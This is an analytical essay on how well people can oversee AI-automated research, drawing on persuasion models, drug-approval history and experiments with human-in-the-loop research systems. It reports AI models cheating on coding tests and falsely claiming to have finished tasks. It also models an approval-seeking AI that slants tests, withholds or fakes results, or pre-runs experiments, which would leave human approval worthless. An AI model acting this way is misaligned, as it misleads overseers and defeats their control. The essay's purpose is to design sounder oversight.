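Even a person who reads everything may approve a false conclusion from an AI that isn't trying to deceive her. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about alignment research. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next, more capable AI is safe. It assumes that the agents are not "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

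The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways. One is deciding how much a test on a small model shows about a more powerful one. Nobody can safely let a dangerous AI act freely to see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures and judge how much these prove. An AI trained on human approval of such judgements will learn people's mistakes along with their insights.

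The remaining mistakes will also be unusually hard to see. Suppose a batch of research contains ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. One obvious error and nine subtle ones get through, so the share of errors that are subtle rises from 50% to 90%. If developers then train the AI on the reviewers' verdicts, it will learn to avoid the obvious errors and keep making the subtle ones, even if it has no intention of hiding them.

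An AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test infer what the test is for. Eventually the agents may use arguments that people cannot follow.

### Ten papers with the same flaw

Papers can each be sound and still lead to a false conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest the next AI is not scheming. Together, the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but much weaker evidence if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption about how AI systems behave.

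Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before reading the papers, a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is scheming. Each paper would certainly look reassuring if the AI were safe, and would look reassuring half the time if it were scheming. After ten reassuring papers, the chance that it is scheming falls to

(1/2)¹⁰ ÷ [1 + (1/2)¹⁰] ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would look reassuring whether or not the AI was scheming. The chance that it is scheming is then

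[0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰] ÷ [1.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰] ≈ 17%.

Another hundred papers with the same assumption would leave it at about 17%. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistakes, and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of more than 100. To do better, she would have to test the assumption itself.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training and internal parameters. Using models from several companies may not help much. Bisht and colleagues tested 12 leading models from four providers and found that they converged on similar ideas when interpreting findings and when proposing hypotheses.

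There is less evidence that honest errors already get past careful reviewers, so the argument is mostly a prediction about harder research and more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. In the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the experts easily saw that the research was poor.

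### The case that people can judge AI research

Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He points out that people usually judge research by the process that produced it as well as by reading it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still consider who wrote and reviewed it. A manager may be able to catch an employee's honest bugs but not deliberately hidden ones, and that is enough if she has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

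For AI, judging the process mostly means predicting how a system will behave where people can't check its answers. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results are some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. Researchers can also try to examine the model's internals for signs of its goals.

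AI can also help people judge research. One AI can break a long argument into smaller claims that are easier to check, or two AIs can argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith suspects that these methods have limits. A large team of untrained workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them. But he only aims to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which should be considerably easier than evaluating research far beyond that level.

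Researchers can test whether such help works. They could plant subtle errors in papers, find reviewers who miss them, and see whether the same reviewers find them with AI assistance. They could also withhold a recent discovery from an AI's training and see whether non-specialists can use the AI to reach it. An organisation could run the first test on its own staff before relying on them to interpret results.

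Bowkis and colleagues reply that the smaller claims may still need difficult judgements. To decide whether an AI is safe, for example, someone has to judge how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree. Existing methods also provide no way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are linked, as with the ten papers. Success on level 2 shows little about level 3 if nobody can ever grade level 3.

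### Which research each argument fits

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because their arguments fit different kinds of research:

- Mathematics: Carlsmith's case is very strong. Bisht and colleagues note that a proof checker either accepts a proof or shows where it fails within seconds. A person still has to confirm that the theorem proved is the one she cares about.
- Research with an agreed numerical score, such as making a model predict text better: Carlsmith's case is strong as long as people choose the score. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if AI agents invent the scores too, a flaw in one will affect everything that later agents optimise for it.
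- Experimental science: Carlsmith's case is good over the long run, because other laboratories can repeat experiments and test new predictions. Correction can be slow, however. In materials science an attempt to make a compound can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result. Bowkis and colleagues add that this process has worked better in physics than in psychology.
- Forecasts, philosophical arguments and overall judgements that an AI is safe: Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger case. Carlsmith himself thinks people have a weak record of evaluating research that they can only think and argue about, and he accepts that a safety case is partly research of this kind.

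Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental parts of alignment research first, then using that automated work to improve the methods for judging the rest. This order is sensible because it begins where people can notice mistakes. But it takes time, and it requires an organisation to wait for better methods before acting on conclusions that nobody can yet check. Physicists could spend decades discovering that light doesn't travel through an ether, but a company that wrongly concludes its next AI is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

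## Deciding on publication and deployment

Human approval of a release may give no real control over an AI that chose which tests to run, because the person deciding has only the evidence from those tests. The release role looks like the safest one for people to keep because the decision comes last, when all the results are in. Even if an AI did the rest of the research, nobody outside the laboratory reads the paper or takes the drug until a person approves it.

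### How a test can make approval worthless

Suppose an AI has developed 100 compounds, 30 safe and 70 unsafe, and nobody knows which are which. A person decides which to release. She gains 1 for each safe compound she approves, loses 1 for each unsafe one, and gets nothing for a refusal, so she approves any compound with at least a 50% chance of being safe. Without a test, she would refuse all 100, because each has only a 30% chance of being safe.

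A test that identified every compound correctly would let her approve the 30 safe ones and gain 30. But the AI designs the test, and its training rewarded approvals whether or not the compounds were safe. The design that wins the most approvals passes all 30 safe compounds and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. For example, the test could check for damage only at a low dose, which would detect the 40 most toxic compounds and miss the 30 that do harm only at higher doses. A compound that passes then has an even chance of being safe, so she approves all 60. Her 30 gains and 30 losses add up to 0, the same as if she had refused everything.

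*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same proportions in an example where a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, and the law requires him to report its full result honestly. In the same way, the person approving compounds could check every measurement and find nothing false.

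The 30 unsafe compounds come from Bayes' rule. If the test passes every safe compound and a fraction x of the unsafe ones, the chance that a passing compound is safe is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x),

which is at least one half as long as x is no more than 3/7. Three sevenths of 70 is 30. If the test passed one more unsafe compound, she would refuse them all.

A greater fear of harm makes her approvals safer but still leaves her with no net gain. Suppose she loses 10 for each unsafe approval. The AI's best test now passes the 30 safe compounds and only three unsafe ones, so she again gets 30 − 30 = 0. Robertson, who studies a judge for whom wrongful convictions weigh more heavily, finds that the prosecutor benefits from persuasion even when the judge is extremely averse to them, provided he doesn't underestimate her aversion. An AI that designed its test for a loss of 1 when the true loss was 10 would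 get no approvals. This gives an approver a reason to hide how much risk she will accept, although the AI could infer it from a log of her past decisions.

The replacement test gives a more favourable result. If a script approved everything, the AI would have no reason to test anything, and all 100 compounds would go out, including the 40 unsafe ones. At a loss of 1 per unsafe approval, the score would be -40. The person raises it to 0 because the threat of refusal forces the AI to screen out the unsafe compounds. But a script that refused everything would also score 0, so the research gives her no benefit beyond what she would get by shutting it down.

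A real AI would rarely hit zero exactly, because it would need to know her standard and build a test with the right error rate. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion also titled *Bayesian persuasion* doubts that anyone could list all the relevant states of the world in most practical cases. That is a fair criticism of the exact result, but a system that learned from past approvals could still come to favour tests of this kind without calculating anything.

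### How US drug regulators gained power

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models drug approval and gradually gives the evaluator more power. A drug company pays for research and gains a fixed amount from approval, whether or not the drug is good. The evaluator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. Both see the results as they arrive and update the probability that the drug is good. If that probability falls too far, the company gives up. How far it must rise before approval depends on how much power the evaluator has.

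An evaluator who can only answer one request is in the same position as the person approving compounds. The company stops its research as soon as approval is barely acceptable to the evaluator, then applies and gets it. Henry and Ottaviani compare this with the United States before 1938. A 1906 law punished companies for adulterating or mislabelling medicines, but they could start selling a drug whenever they liked. A council of the American Medical Association screened drugs using information from the manufacturers. It could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't ask for more research.

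In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then made companies submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug, and the agency gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. An evaluator with this power will not approve a drug that is as likely to be bad as good. Approving it has no expected benefit, so she loses nothing by waiting for another result, which might prevent a mistake. She keeps asking for evidence until the expected loss from delaying a probably good drug exceeds the expected benefit of the next result.

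Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used this power to keep thalidomide off the American market. From 1960 she repeatedly told the manufacturer that its safety data were inadequate, and reports from Europe then linked the drug to severe birth defects. But the 1938 law had serious gaps. A company could normally start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. The manufacturer had also supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which did not require the agency's approval.

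After thalidomide, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required evidence that a drug worked as well as evidence that it was safe, and the FDA's silence no longer counted as approval. Henry and Ottaviani concentrate on another change, which let the FDA set standards for testing before the research began, for example by defining the margin of error. They treat the modern agency as an evaluator that commits to a standard in advance, though they say their model matches the law only roughly.

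In the model, this most powerful evaluator sets a lower standard than one who decides case by case. A company that expects repeated demands for more evidence will give up sooner, and some of the drugs it abandons will be good. The evaluator loses very little by lowering the standard slightly, and doing so persuades the company to continue.

Some invented numbers for the same 100 compounds show the trade-off. A developer tests each one until the chance that it is safe reaches the approver's standard, S, or falls to a level, s, at which the developer gives up. On average the final chance must equal the starting chance of 30%, so the share of compounds that win approval is

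(0.3 − s) ÷ (S − s).

With S = 90% and s = 15%, that is 20 compounds, 18 of them safe. The values of S and s in the table are assumptions, ordered as the theory predicts. The net gain does not include losses from delay.

| What the approver can do | Approves at | Developer gives up at | Safe approved | Unsafe approved | Approver's net gain | Safe abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one request | 50% | about 5% | 28 | 28 | 0 | 2 |
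| Demand more evidence | 90% | 15% | 18 | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Fix the standard in advance | 80% | about 9% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

Fixing the standard at 80% approves four more unsafe compounds than deciding case by case, but it also approves six more safe ones. The approver's gain rises from 16 to 18, and the developer gets 30 approvals instead of 20. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides do at least as well with a standard fixed in advance as with case-by-case demands. But the approver has to keep to the standard. When a compound reaches 80%, she will be tempted to ask for one more test, and a developer who expects that will again give up early.

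The FDA can also intervene before a drug is tested on people, because companies must apply to start human trials, usually with results from animals. Henry and Ottaviani cite a count of 1,410 applications in 2013. The agency put 8.9% of them on hold and eventually authorised about half of those it had held. The regulator therefore has part of the choosing role as well as the release role. For an AI research director, the equivalent would be a person who sets the tests and the passing score before the AI begins, instead of waiting for the AI to present a case for release.

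### When a strict approver stops good research

Strict approval can lead companies to abandon useful drugs, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody sees those drugs. In the table, the approver who answers one request loses two safe compounds this way, while the one who demands more evidence loses 12. Henry and Ottaviani find that whenever research costs money, companies give up earlier than is best for society, and a stricter evaluator makes this worse. If research is expensive enough, society does best with the weakest evaluator, even though she approves more bad drugs. Delay has a similar effect, since patients have to wait for good drugs as well as bad ones.

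This conclusion partly depends on whose benefits count. Henry and Ottaviani add the company's payoff to the evaluator's, so the company's gain from selling a bad drug partly offsets the harm to patients. That is reasonable when the gain goes to people, but counting an AI's reward for getting approvals the same way would be strange. If only the evaluator's gains and losses count, the one-request arrangement can never come out ahead, because she gets nothing from the research under it.

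The argument for leniency also depends on research being expensive. If research were free and delay did no harm, an evaluator who fixed the standard in advance would get complete information and make no mistakes. AI could bring some research closer to this ideal. If an AI can run another thousand software tests overnight, a strict standard for releasing software will rarely stop a good project. A clinical trial that has to recruit patients and follow them for years will remain expensive even if an AI designs it perfectly, so the argument still applies to drugs.

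In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the evaluator also sees all the research, or at least knows how long it lasted. An AI that could run 20 trials privately and submit only the best would undermine even a very strict standard.

### Deciding before the results exist

Some scientific journals now accept papers before the results exist. For these papers, called Registered Reports, reviewers judge the question and methods before the researchers collect data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow it. The researchers then have no reason to abandon the paper for fear that a disappointing result will get it rejected.

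*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the Registered Reports.

A success rate of 96% is implausibly high. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is a common target, and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of studies would succeed. If half were true, the expected rate would be

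0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%,

which is close to the rate in the Registered Reports.

The comparison doesn't prove that the format caused the whole difference. Researchers chose the format, and they may have chosen Registered Reports for riskier ideas. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. However, the Registered Reports that weren't replications still found support for their hypotheses only about half the time, so replications explain only a small part of the gap.

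*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a similar drop in medicine. It examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had publicly registered the main outcome in advance for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. After registration, a team whose drug failed to prevent heart attacks couldn't quietly switch the main outcome to blood pressure.

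Much else changed between the two periods being compared. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may already have found the easiest improvements. Reporting rules also became stricter at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor a change in the use of placebos explained the drop, but with only 55 trials they couldn't isolate the effect of registration.

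Both studies suggest that deciding in advance prevents many false successes, though neither measures how many. It guards against choices made after seeing the data, but not against bias in the plan itself. A company could openly register a plan with unequal doses, like those in some sponsored antipsychotic trials. A newer problem is that if an experiment runs entirely on a computer, an AI could run it first and register the "plan" afterwards. To rule this out, the person approving the plan would need a record of the AI's earlier computations that the AI couldn't alter.

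### Stopping a paper and stopping a product

Publication and deployment need separate decisions. A drug needs factories, distributors and doctors, all of whom can refuse to take part, and a regulator can limit its use or withdraw it. A company that keeps an AI model on its own servers can also hold it back, as OpenAI reportedly did when it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A paper needs only one outlet. If a journal rejects it, the authors can try another or simply post it online, and once other people have copied it, a retraction can correct the record but can't make them forget a dangerous method. (Publishing an AI model's weights is deployment, but it is about as hard to reverse.)

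Even a journal's acceptance of a paper can mean less than readers assume. Business Standard's *Audit finds 3,000 biomedical papers with fake citations amid AI surge* describes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of 2.5 million biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026. The audit found 4,046 references to nonexistent works in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. The affected papers are a small fraction of the total, but confirming that a reference exists is one of the easiest checks a journal could make.

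A paper is especially hard to stop when the work is finished and the results are true. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a substitute for people. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

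By then the teams had already done the experiments, the journals' reviewers had read the papers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September. The board could advise the journals but couldn't compel them. Flu researchers and health officials also had a legitimate use for the details, since knowing the mutations could help them watch for similar changes in wild viruses. There was no workable system for sharing the details only with people who had such a use for them.

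In March 2012 the board considered revised versions. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. Both appeared in full, in May and June. The board changed its mind partly because the revisions and new information had changed some members' view of the risks and benefits. But it also had little room to decide otherwise, and a refusal would have meant withholding only some details, which many people already knew.

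The board had information but very little power, and it became involved only after the experiments were done. Whoever funded or approved them could have asked beforehand what they would do with a result too dangerous to publish. The US government took a step in that direction in March 2012 by telling its agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and to manage its risks. When an AI directs the research, someone also has to ask this question before the experiment, especially if the AI can send files outside the laboratory.

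### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had largely produced. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant enough. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

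Human checking takes far longer. International Business Times notes that major results in mathematics typically take months or even years to review. Even at one working week per manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 15 person-years, and many would have only a few qualified reviewers in the world. Those people are also getting busier. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

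Software can do some of the checking. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer verify every step of an argument once someone has translated it into Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that Lean hasn't checked.

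The first errors turned up almost immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI revised 14 more. The company had misjudged a proof before. In February it attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts found a mistake in one of the proofs it had been confident about. After hearing from the experts, OpenAI said that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct.

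Many of the papers are also difficult to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and considered seven of them notable; Lean had verified only one.

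OpenAI never claimed to have checked everything. It called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that the unformalised ones might contain errors. Someone at the company presumably approved the release, but they selected for importance, so their approval is very weak evidence that a particular proof is correct.

An outside group had even less control, because it could make recommendations but could not stop the release. OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians, and adopted some of its advice. The panel had asked companies to disclose the model and prompts they used, but Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that OpenAI disclosed neither. According to a rival group quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the panel's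 first recommendation was that companies should not test advanced problems on their internal models.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This standard would have been fixed in advance and easy to apply. OpenAI had come closer to this standard in August, when it released only ten results, with Lean versions, although Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many attempts had failed. But publication let experts start looking for mistakes at once, and the advisory panel had urged companies to publish promptly. If a company keeps correct proofs to itself for a year, other mathematicians may waste that year on problems it has already solved. Releasing the verified results immediately and the others as Lean checked them would have avoided most of the errors but caused some delay.

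A correct result in pure mathematics could be more dangerous than an error, which rarely hurts anyone before someone corrects it. Tom's Hardware mentions concerns that AI's growing mathematical ability could undermine the cryptography that protects computer systems and money. If a model found a practical way to break a widely used cipher, a Lean check would confirm that the mathematics behind the attack was sound, and a rule of publishing verified results first would then prioritize its publication.

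## How the roles depend on one another

Whether a person's approval protects anyone depends on who designed the tests and who ran them. The example of the 100 compounds shows this when we move people from one role to another. As before, 30 compounds are safe and 70 are unsafe. Using a safe one scores 1, using an unsafe one scores -1, and the AI tries to get compounds approved whether or not they are safe.

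If people approve the compounds but the AI designs the test, it can slant the test so that 30 unsafe compounds pass along with the 30 safe ones. The net gain is then 0, even if people read the data perfectly. If people design a perfect test but the AI decides which compounds to use, it ignores the results and uses all 100, for a net loss of 40. If people hold both roles, they approve only the safe compounds, for a net gain of 30.

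Now suppose people must decide whether to use each compound based only on the AI's written summary, which they can't verify. The AI gains from every approval, so it describes all 100 compounds as safe. A careful person learns nothing from this, refuses everything and gets 0, while a trusting person approves everything and gets −40.

The same problem arises if people design a perfect test but leave the AI to run it and record the results. Nothing forces the AI to run the test they designed, so a reported pass is no stronger evidence than the summary. Human execution matters because it guarantees that the results come from the designed test. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a key assumption of their model that the party seeking approval can't distort or conceal the result. In a laboratory, a technician who runs the test could provide this guarantee, as could a record that the AI can't alter.

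| Who designs the test | Who runs it and records the results | Who decides on use | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | People | 30 |
| People | AI | People | 0 if careful, −40 if trusting |
| AI | People | People | 0 |
| AI | AI | People | 0 if careful, −40 if trusting |
| People or AI | People or AI | AI | −40 |

Again, a careful person who holds only the release role does no better than if the research were shut down. People who design and run the test but don't decide on use do even worse, because the AI uses all 100 compounds anyway. The choosing role is therefore worth 30 if people hold the other two roles, and nothing if the AI decides on use.

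### When people are only partly reliable

The table treats each role as either perfect or absent. In practice, people's test might detect a share d of the unsafe compounds, the laboratory might run and record it faithfully with probability x, and the person reading the results might recognise a failure with probability r. If these weaknesses are independent and every safe compound passes, people stop a share d·x·r of the unsafe compounds. Approving everything that passes then gives a net gain of

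30 − 70(1 − d·x·r) = 70·d·x·r − 40.

This is positive only if d·x·r is above 4/7, or about 57%. With all three at 95%, the gain is about 20. At 90% it is about 11. At 80%, people stop only 51% of the unsafe compounds and would lose about 4 by approving every compound they don't stop, so they should refuse everything. Three fairly good checks can therefore be worth nothing together, and an organisation that assessed each one separately might not notice.

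*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies the reliability of execution in more detail. A sender announces how an institution will produce a report. With probability x the institution follows that plan, and otherwise the sender secretly chooses what the report says. At x = 1 this is Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, and at x = 0 the sender always chooses what the report says.

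They find that a small fall in x can make persuasion collapse. In the compounds example, with a perfect test and a perfect reader, an AI that fakes passes whenever it can gets 60 approvals at x = 4/7. When x is just below 4/7, a careful person refuses all 100 compounds. An AI that wants approvals therefore has its own reason to let people witness its experiments.

Lipnowski and colleagues also show that an unreliable institution sometimes helps the person reading the report. In their example, a head of state commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest, and the firm can invest a lot, a little or nothing. If the bank is fully reliable, the head of state chooses a vague report and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is reliable only two thirds of the time, the head of state has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and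 the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. An approver might benefit in the same way if she could allow limited use of a compound, but she would not if she could only approve or refuse it, because the AI would adjust its test to leave her expected payoff at 0.

People don't have to run every test to make the record trustworthy. Suppose the AI runs the people's perfect test and reports which compounds passed. A technician reruns two of the reported passes, chosen at random, and the approver refuses the whole batch if either fails. An honest AI gets 30 approvals. If it adds one unsafe compound to the list, it gets

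31 × (30/31) × (29/30) = 29

approvals on average, and if it lists all 100, it gets about 9. Honesty gets it the most approvals. With only one rerun, the average is 30 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to be honest. This works only if the AI can't predict which compounds the technician will pick and the approver really would refuse a batch that is mostly safe.

Execution also affects how well people can choose. *Beyond Autonomy*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a large study in which research ideas from language models looked more novel on paper than experts' ideas. That advantage collapsed once people had seen the ideas carried out. Someone choosing between proposals without such results could easily have favoured the wrong ones.

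### What the example assumes

The results depend most on the assumption that the AI wants approvals regardless of safety. If it wanted only safe compounds approved and could identify them, every arrangement in the table would give 30 as long as people trusted it, and the human roles would add nothing. Between these extremes, bringing the AI's preferences closer to the approver's isn't always better for the approver. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer preferences can lead the sender, here the AI, to reveal less information.

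In the version of Henry and Ottaviani's model where the evaluator can answer only one request, the company controls when the measurements stop but not how the test is designed. The outcome still approaches the one with a slanted test as research becomes nearly free and delay nearly harmless. People who design each measurement but let the AI decide how many to take could therefore still end up with 0.

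Letting the AI withhold results makes less difference than one might expect if people suspect it of doing so. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender runs experiments privately and can withhold results but not falsify them. The sender can still achieve the same outcome as in the original model if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response that the sender never prefers to the outcomes of successful persuasion. For the compounds, that response is refusal, so the AI could still get 60 approvals and leave a careful person at 0. A person who didn't suspect hidden tests could do much worse.

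The AI could also make statements that are true but incomplete, as in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025). For example, it could say only that a compound does no damage at a low dose. A person who accepts that statement could get 0, as with the slanted test. If she announces beforehand that she will accept only proof of safety at every dose, and the AI can provide it, she gets 30. By setting the standard of proof, she takes over the design of the test, although the AI still carries it out.

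The example also ignores the value of people's time. If the time they spent designing, running and reading the tests were worth more than 30, they would do better to refuse everything.

### The last chance to prevent each harm

People in later roles have more information but fewer ways to prevent harm. The person deciding on release can see the results, but she can't undo an explosion during the experiment. For each harm, the table gives the last role able to act before it becomes irreversible, and what the person in that role needs. The table is based on the order of events in a research programme, since nobody seems to have tested this experimentally.

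| Harm | When it becomes irreversible | Last role able to act | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | The dangerous step begins | Execution | A plan that makes the hazard clear |
| Dangerous knowledge | A copy leaves the laboratory | Release if the result is secure, otherwise choosing | A forecast of what the experiment could reveal |
| Unsafe product | Someone uses it and suffers lasting harm | Release | A sound test and a trustworthy record |
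| Slow drift of the research agenda | The money, staff or equipment for other research is gone | Choosing | A view of the whole programme |
| Flawed successor AI | It gains control of its own tests, or a copy escapes | Release, including for use inside the company | Safety evidence that doesn't rely on the AI being replaced |

To prevent accidents, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recommends accepting low-risk decisions automatically and requiring human approval for safety-critical actions. This requires knowing in advance which actions are safety-critical.

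The last person able to stop an unsafe product may be badly placed to judge it. Before American companies had to submit safety data, the last people who could have stopped Elixir Sulfanilamide were patients and their doctors, who had no guarantee that anyone had tested its safety.

A research programme can gradually abandon the questions people cared about even if every experiment is harmless and well executed. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) suggests why a person who reads only the finished papers might miss this agenda drift. It compared human researchers' experiments with the designs AI systems produced from the same ideas. Average agreement was only 0.36 out of 1, and 0.31 for the experimental setup. When the systems received the findings and had to write the paper, agreement on interpretation was 0.64. A different design isn't necessarily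 worse, but the AI systems resembled human researchers least at a stage that readers of the paper don't see directly.

Unlike a flawed drug, a flawed successor AI may take over some of the roles in the next round of research, and could design the safety tests for its own replacement. One mistaken release could therefore weaken every later check, so the decision to use a new AI internally is at least as important as the decision to sell it.

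### AI economists with and without supervision

Few experiments have compared ways of dividing research between people and AI. The largest comparison here concerns Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research (HLER), a system in which AI agents propose questions about a dataset, plan the analysis, and write and review a paper. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared it with an unconstrained system that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. HLER differed in two main ways:

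- Human approval: a researcher chose the question, reviewed the method for establishing cause and effect, and decided whether to publish.
- Fixed computation: predetermined code prepared the data and calculated the results, whereas in the unconstrained system the AI wrote its own code for this.

In the main comparison of the 280-run experiment, each system did 100 runs across four datasets. Three expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the HLER runs. The gap was widest, at 88% against 16%, for Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty, which were probably rare in the model's training data.

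Human approval and fixed computation changed together in this comparison, so it can't give either one the credit. A further 80 runs on two of the datasets varied them separately:

| | People approve | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI writes the code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Each cell covers only 20 runs. With the rows combined, 13 of 40 runs failed with human approval and 21 of 40 failed without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in nine. The evidence for fixed code is stronger, since 11 of 40 runs failed with it and 23 of 40 without it. Like human execution in the compounds example, the fixed code ensures that the analysis is the one the plan described. No run tested the three human approvals separately, so the experiment can't show whether choosing the question, reviewing the method or deciding on publication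 mattered most.

The scoring also favours HLER. When a researcher refused to publish a flawed study, the run counted as a success. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop false claims, but someone who refused every paper would have achieved a failure rate of 0%. In HLER, 35 of the 100 runs failed the reviewers' standard for causal evidence, yet only 16 counted as failures. At least 19 flawed runs therefore weren't counted as failures, presumably because a researcher had refused them. Including them raises HLER's failure rate to at least 35%, which is still about half the rate of the unconstrained system.

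One refusal shows how the roles worked together. The AI proposed studying whether a health insurance scheme in rural China affected inflammation, by comparing rural people with city dwellers before and after the scheme began. The researcher approved the question. The method is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a diagnostic test in the fixed code showed that they weren't. The AI played this problem down in its early drafts, but later rounds of AI review made it explicit, and the researcher refused to publish. The researcher could make that decision with the relevant evidence because the AI had no control over the test.

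More information about a dataset can improve an AI's research questions without a person choosing among them. In an earlier test of the system, *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) found that 87% of the AI's proposed questions were feasible when it received a detailed profile of the dataset, compared with 41% when it received only the dataset's name and a broad description. This improvement came before anyone selected a question.

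A better experiment would place people at different stages and change nothing else. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) includes such a comparison, with people involved only before the experiments in one version and only afterwards in another. It argues that human expertise is more useful at a few important decisions than spread evenly across the whole process. Its system can also learn to pause for approval more often at stages where the researcher often overrides it and less often where she nearly always agrees. This saves time if past proposals are a good guide to future ones, but a harmful proposal that follows many harmless ones could receive less scrutiny.

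### Prolific's test of an automated research loop

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a much smaller test. Prolific sells access to human participants for research, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI research needs people. It asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, to improve a small language model by training it on pairs of answers, one labelled better than the other. The agent planned 50 experiments of about ten minutes each and decided after each one whether to keep the change. (Five never ran because of software errors.)

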